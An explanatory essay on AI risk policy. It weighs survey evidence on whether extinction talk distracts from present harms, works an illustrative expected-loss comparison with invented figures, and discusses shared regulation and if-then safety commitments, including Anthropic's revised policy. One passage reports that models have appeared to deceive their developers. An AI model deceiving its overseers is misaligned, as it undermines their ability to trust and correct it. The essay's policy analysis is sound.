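### Do distant risks distract people from present ones?

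Much of the dispute rests on the claim that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first included 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June.

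One group in each experiment read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about immediate harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

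The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risk by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Clear after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
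| Capability, first experiment | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| Capability, third experiment | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood, second experiment | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood, third experiment | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact, second experiment | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| Impact, third experiment | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all 69 were false, three or four would still pass the usual 5% test by chance, on average. Only the second experiment's result on impact supports the distraction claim. The third experiment, which was larger and asked each person to rate every statement, did not reproduce that result. Its participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

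This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about bias or job losses. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further and treats the distraction claim as refuted. Hoes concludes more cautiously, according to the University of Zurich, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

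Hoes and Gilardi measured attitudes, not budgets, legislation, research grants or the time officials spend on each problem. People can rate two dangers highly without giving anything up, but a parliament that spends a week on one bill can't spend that week on another. The participants also read five headlines in a single survey, which is very different from years of news coverage. By 2024, even the control group had probably heard plenty about AI and the end of the world.

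Talk of extinction may not hold enough of the general public's attention to crowd out much concern about other risks. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises more when people hear about risks to jobs, relationships or mental health. If crowding out happens, it is more likely among the much smaller number of people who allocate money and time.

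There is only weak evidence that attention to catastrophic risks reduces attention to present harms. The 2025 edition of Bengio and colleagues' report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition deliberately left these out to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems, partly to complement a United Nations panel with a broader remit. Strauss and colleagues suspected a similar effect on corporate research, but their count of papers could not establish it. A better test would compare spending on present harms over several years between funders who took up catastrophic risks and funders who did not.

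### Frequent small losses and a rare large one

Suppose that an AI product causes 1,000 incidents a year at $10,000 each, and that the same technology has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a single loss of $100 billion. (All the figures in this comparison are invented.) The expected yearly losses are:

1,000 × $10,000 = $10 million

0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million

The loss that has never happened is ten times larger in expectation than the loss from ordinary incidents. The two would be equal if its yearly chance were 0.01%, and below that the ordinary incidents would have the larger expected loss. Forecasters' estimates of rare catastrophes often differ by more than a factor of ten, so two reasonable people could easily disagree about which is larger.

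Even if they agreed on the probability, they would not know where to spend their money, because a larger expected loss isn't necessarily cheaper to reduce. The table compares three ways to spend $2 million a year.

| What $2 million buys | Expected loss avoided | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Better checking halves the 1,000 incidents | $5 million | $2.50 |
| A safeguard cuts the chance of catastrophe by a tenth, to 0.09% | $10 million | $5.00 |
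| A safeguard cuts the chance by a hundredth, to 0.099% | $1 million | $0.50 |

The safeguard against the unobserved risk is the better choice if it removes more than a twentieth of that risk. But the company can count incidents after a year to find out whether the checking worked, and it has no comparable way to tell whether the safeguard cut the risk by a tenth or by a hundredth. Someone who puts observed harms first can accept the whole calculation and still prefer the checking because its effect can be measured.

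Returns also tend to fall as spending rises. If a second $2 million spent on checking prevented only another 100 incidents, it would avoid $1 million in losses, or 50 cents per dollar. That money would probably do more good elsewhere, so it makes little sense to deal with one class of risk completely before starting on the other.

Sometimes the best way to spend money on a risk is to find out how likely it is. Suppose a programme costs $30 million a year and would halve the chance of the catastrophe. It avoids $50 million in expected losses if the yearly chance is 0.1%, but only $5 million if the chance is 0.01%. Someone who considers the two equally likely expects it to avoid $27.5 million, which is less than it costs. If a $1 million study could settle which figure is right, there would be a one-in-two chance of finding that the programme is worth $20 million more than it costs. That chance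 is worth $10 million, so the study is worth funding even though the programme isn't worth funding without it.

The comparison counts a dollar lost by a poor family the same as a dollar lost by a bank, and it leaves out any duty to people whom a product has already injured. It is also useful only for losses that people are willing to put a limit on. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, if someone treats extinction as an infinite loss, any probability above zero would outweigh every other problem.

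### Separate budgets and shared measures

Giving present and possible harms separate budgets is a simple way to keep one from crowding out the other. A regulator might reserve 70% of its money for complaints and incidents and 30% for harms that nobody has seen. Officials could then take up a new worry about pathogens without closing the unit that handles deepfakes. But somebody has to choose the percentages, and a fixed split will go out of date as evidence arrives. Separate budgets also wouldn't help when a measure against one risk makes another worse. Releasing models openly, for example, spreads power more widely and helps defenders, but nobody can recall the models if they turn out to be dangerous.

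Some measures work against both kinds of harm. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend transparency rules, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and international cooperation. AI Futures Project supports all four and describes the two men as "maybe 75% allies".

Casper and colleagues explain why process regulation needn't wait for proof. They distinguish it, as regulation of how developers go about their work, from substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems. In the food industry, a compulsory nutrition label is process regulation, while a ban on an ingredient is substantive. A shortage of evidence may be a reason to postpone the ban, but it is a reason to introduce the label sooner, because the label produces evidence.

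They list 15 such measures for AI, including model registration, outside risk assessments and reports on how people use a system after release. By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States one. California and New York have since passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks.

Companies may object that paperwork is expensive and that reporting rules later become bans. Casper and colleagues answer that large developers already do much of this work voluntarily, and that if the reports persuade lawmakers to go further, the evidence will have served its purpose. The second answer is good, but the first is less reassuring for a small developer without compliance staff. Most of the 15 measures, however, are aimed at frontier systems.

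Other shared measures make society better able to absorb harm from any source. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest screening synthetic DNA orders and paying experts to find security flaws in hospitals, schools and power grids. Both would also help against attackers who don't use AI. They admit that governments have invested little in such work, which requires many agencies to cooperate for years, whereas restricting a few companies takes only one government order.

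Although the two sides support some of the same measures, they still disagree about whether to restrict powerful models before they cause harm. AI Futures Project expects that if AI systems become far more capable than people, ordinary security will offer little protection against them.

### Costly measures that wait for evidence

If-then commitments, the usual form of developers' safety frameworks, are an attempt at a compromise on whether unobserved risks should receive less attention. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, describes it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model reaches a stated ability before the required safeguards are ready, the developer has to delay the model until they are.

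In his main example, the model can advise a malicious novice well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer with such a model may offer it only in ways that reliably stop a determined person from getting that advice. It must also store the model where terrorists are very unlikely to obtain it. If it can't do both, it should neither release the model nor keep it.

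People can support testing for a danger, and adding strong safeguards if it appears, without agreeing on when it will arrive. Someone who expects it next year can expect the safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive has agreed to little more than the cost of testing. Simple tests can keep that cost down. For example, if a model answers biology questions worse than a person without the latest AI, an expensive laboratory trial is unnecessary.

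In 2024 a group of academics who advocate evidence-based policy called for a "blueprint" that would match possible conditions, such as a new ability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. Transformer noted that the idea strongly resembled if-then commitments. Casper and colleagues consider the group's proposals too vague to act on, a fair criticism of any trigger that doesn't specify a test and a response.

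Anthropic built its safety policy on such commitments in September 2023, and its February 2026 review of the policy was mixed. The policy led the company to develop better filters against weapons advice, which it introduced in May 2025, and other developers adopted similar policies. But the thresholds proved much harder to apply than Anthropic had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can't make a strong case that the risk is low, but the tests aren't demanding enough to show that the risk is high. Anthropic added the safeguards anyway, but the inconclusive results did little to persuade governments or competitors to act.

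The revised policy no longer implies that Anthropic will pause if it can't keep risks acceptably low. It presents the most demanding safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and adds public goals and regular risk reports. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company reasoned that if one developer stops while others carry on, less careful companies may take the lead. The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

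Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise that the company would not have kept. They still worry that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* is harsher about the industry. It describes triggers that people might have written in 2020, such as a model that appears to deceive its developers, and points out that models have since done such things and development has continued. The post is right that people readily accept a condition while it seems remote, although nobody had made those promises and "appears to deceive" would be a poor trigger.

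These difficulties are better reasons to change the design than to abandon it. An outside body should decide whether a model has met the condition, since the developer loses money by saying yes. The commitment also needs a rule for inconclusive tests, such as applying the safeguards until there is better evidence. If one company can't afford to stop alone, the condition has to bind its competitors too, which probably requires a law.

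The other weakness is timing. If a safeguard takes three years to build and the evidence arrives six months before the danger, a commitment to start work only when the evidence arrives will fail even if everyone keeps it. Anthropic cites a standard from the research organisation RAND for protecting models against the most capable state hackers, which RAND describes as "currently not possible" to meet. A developer that waits until it has a model such hackers would want to steal will have started too late. Design, hiring and testing are slow but fairly cheap, so they have to begin while the risk is still hypothetical. Only the expensive step, such as withholding a finished model, can wait for the evidence.
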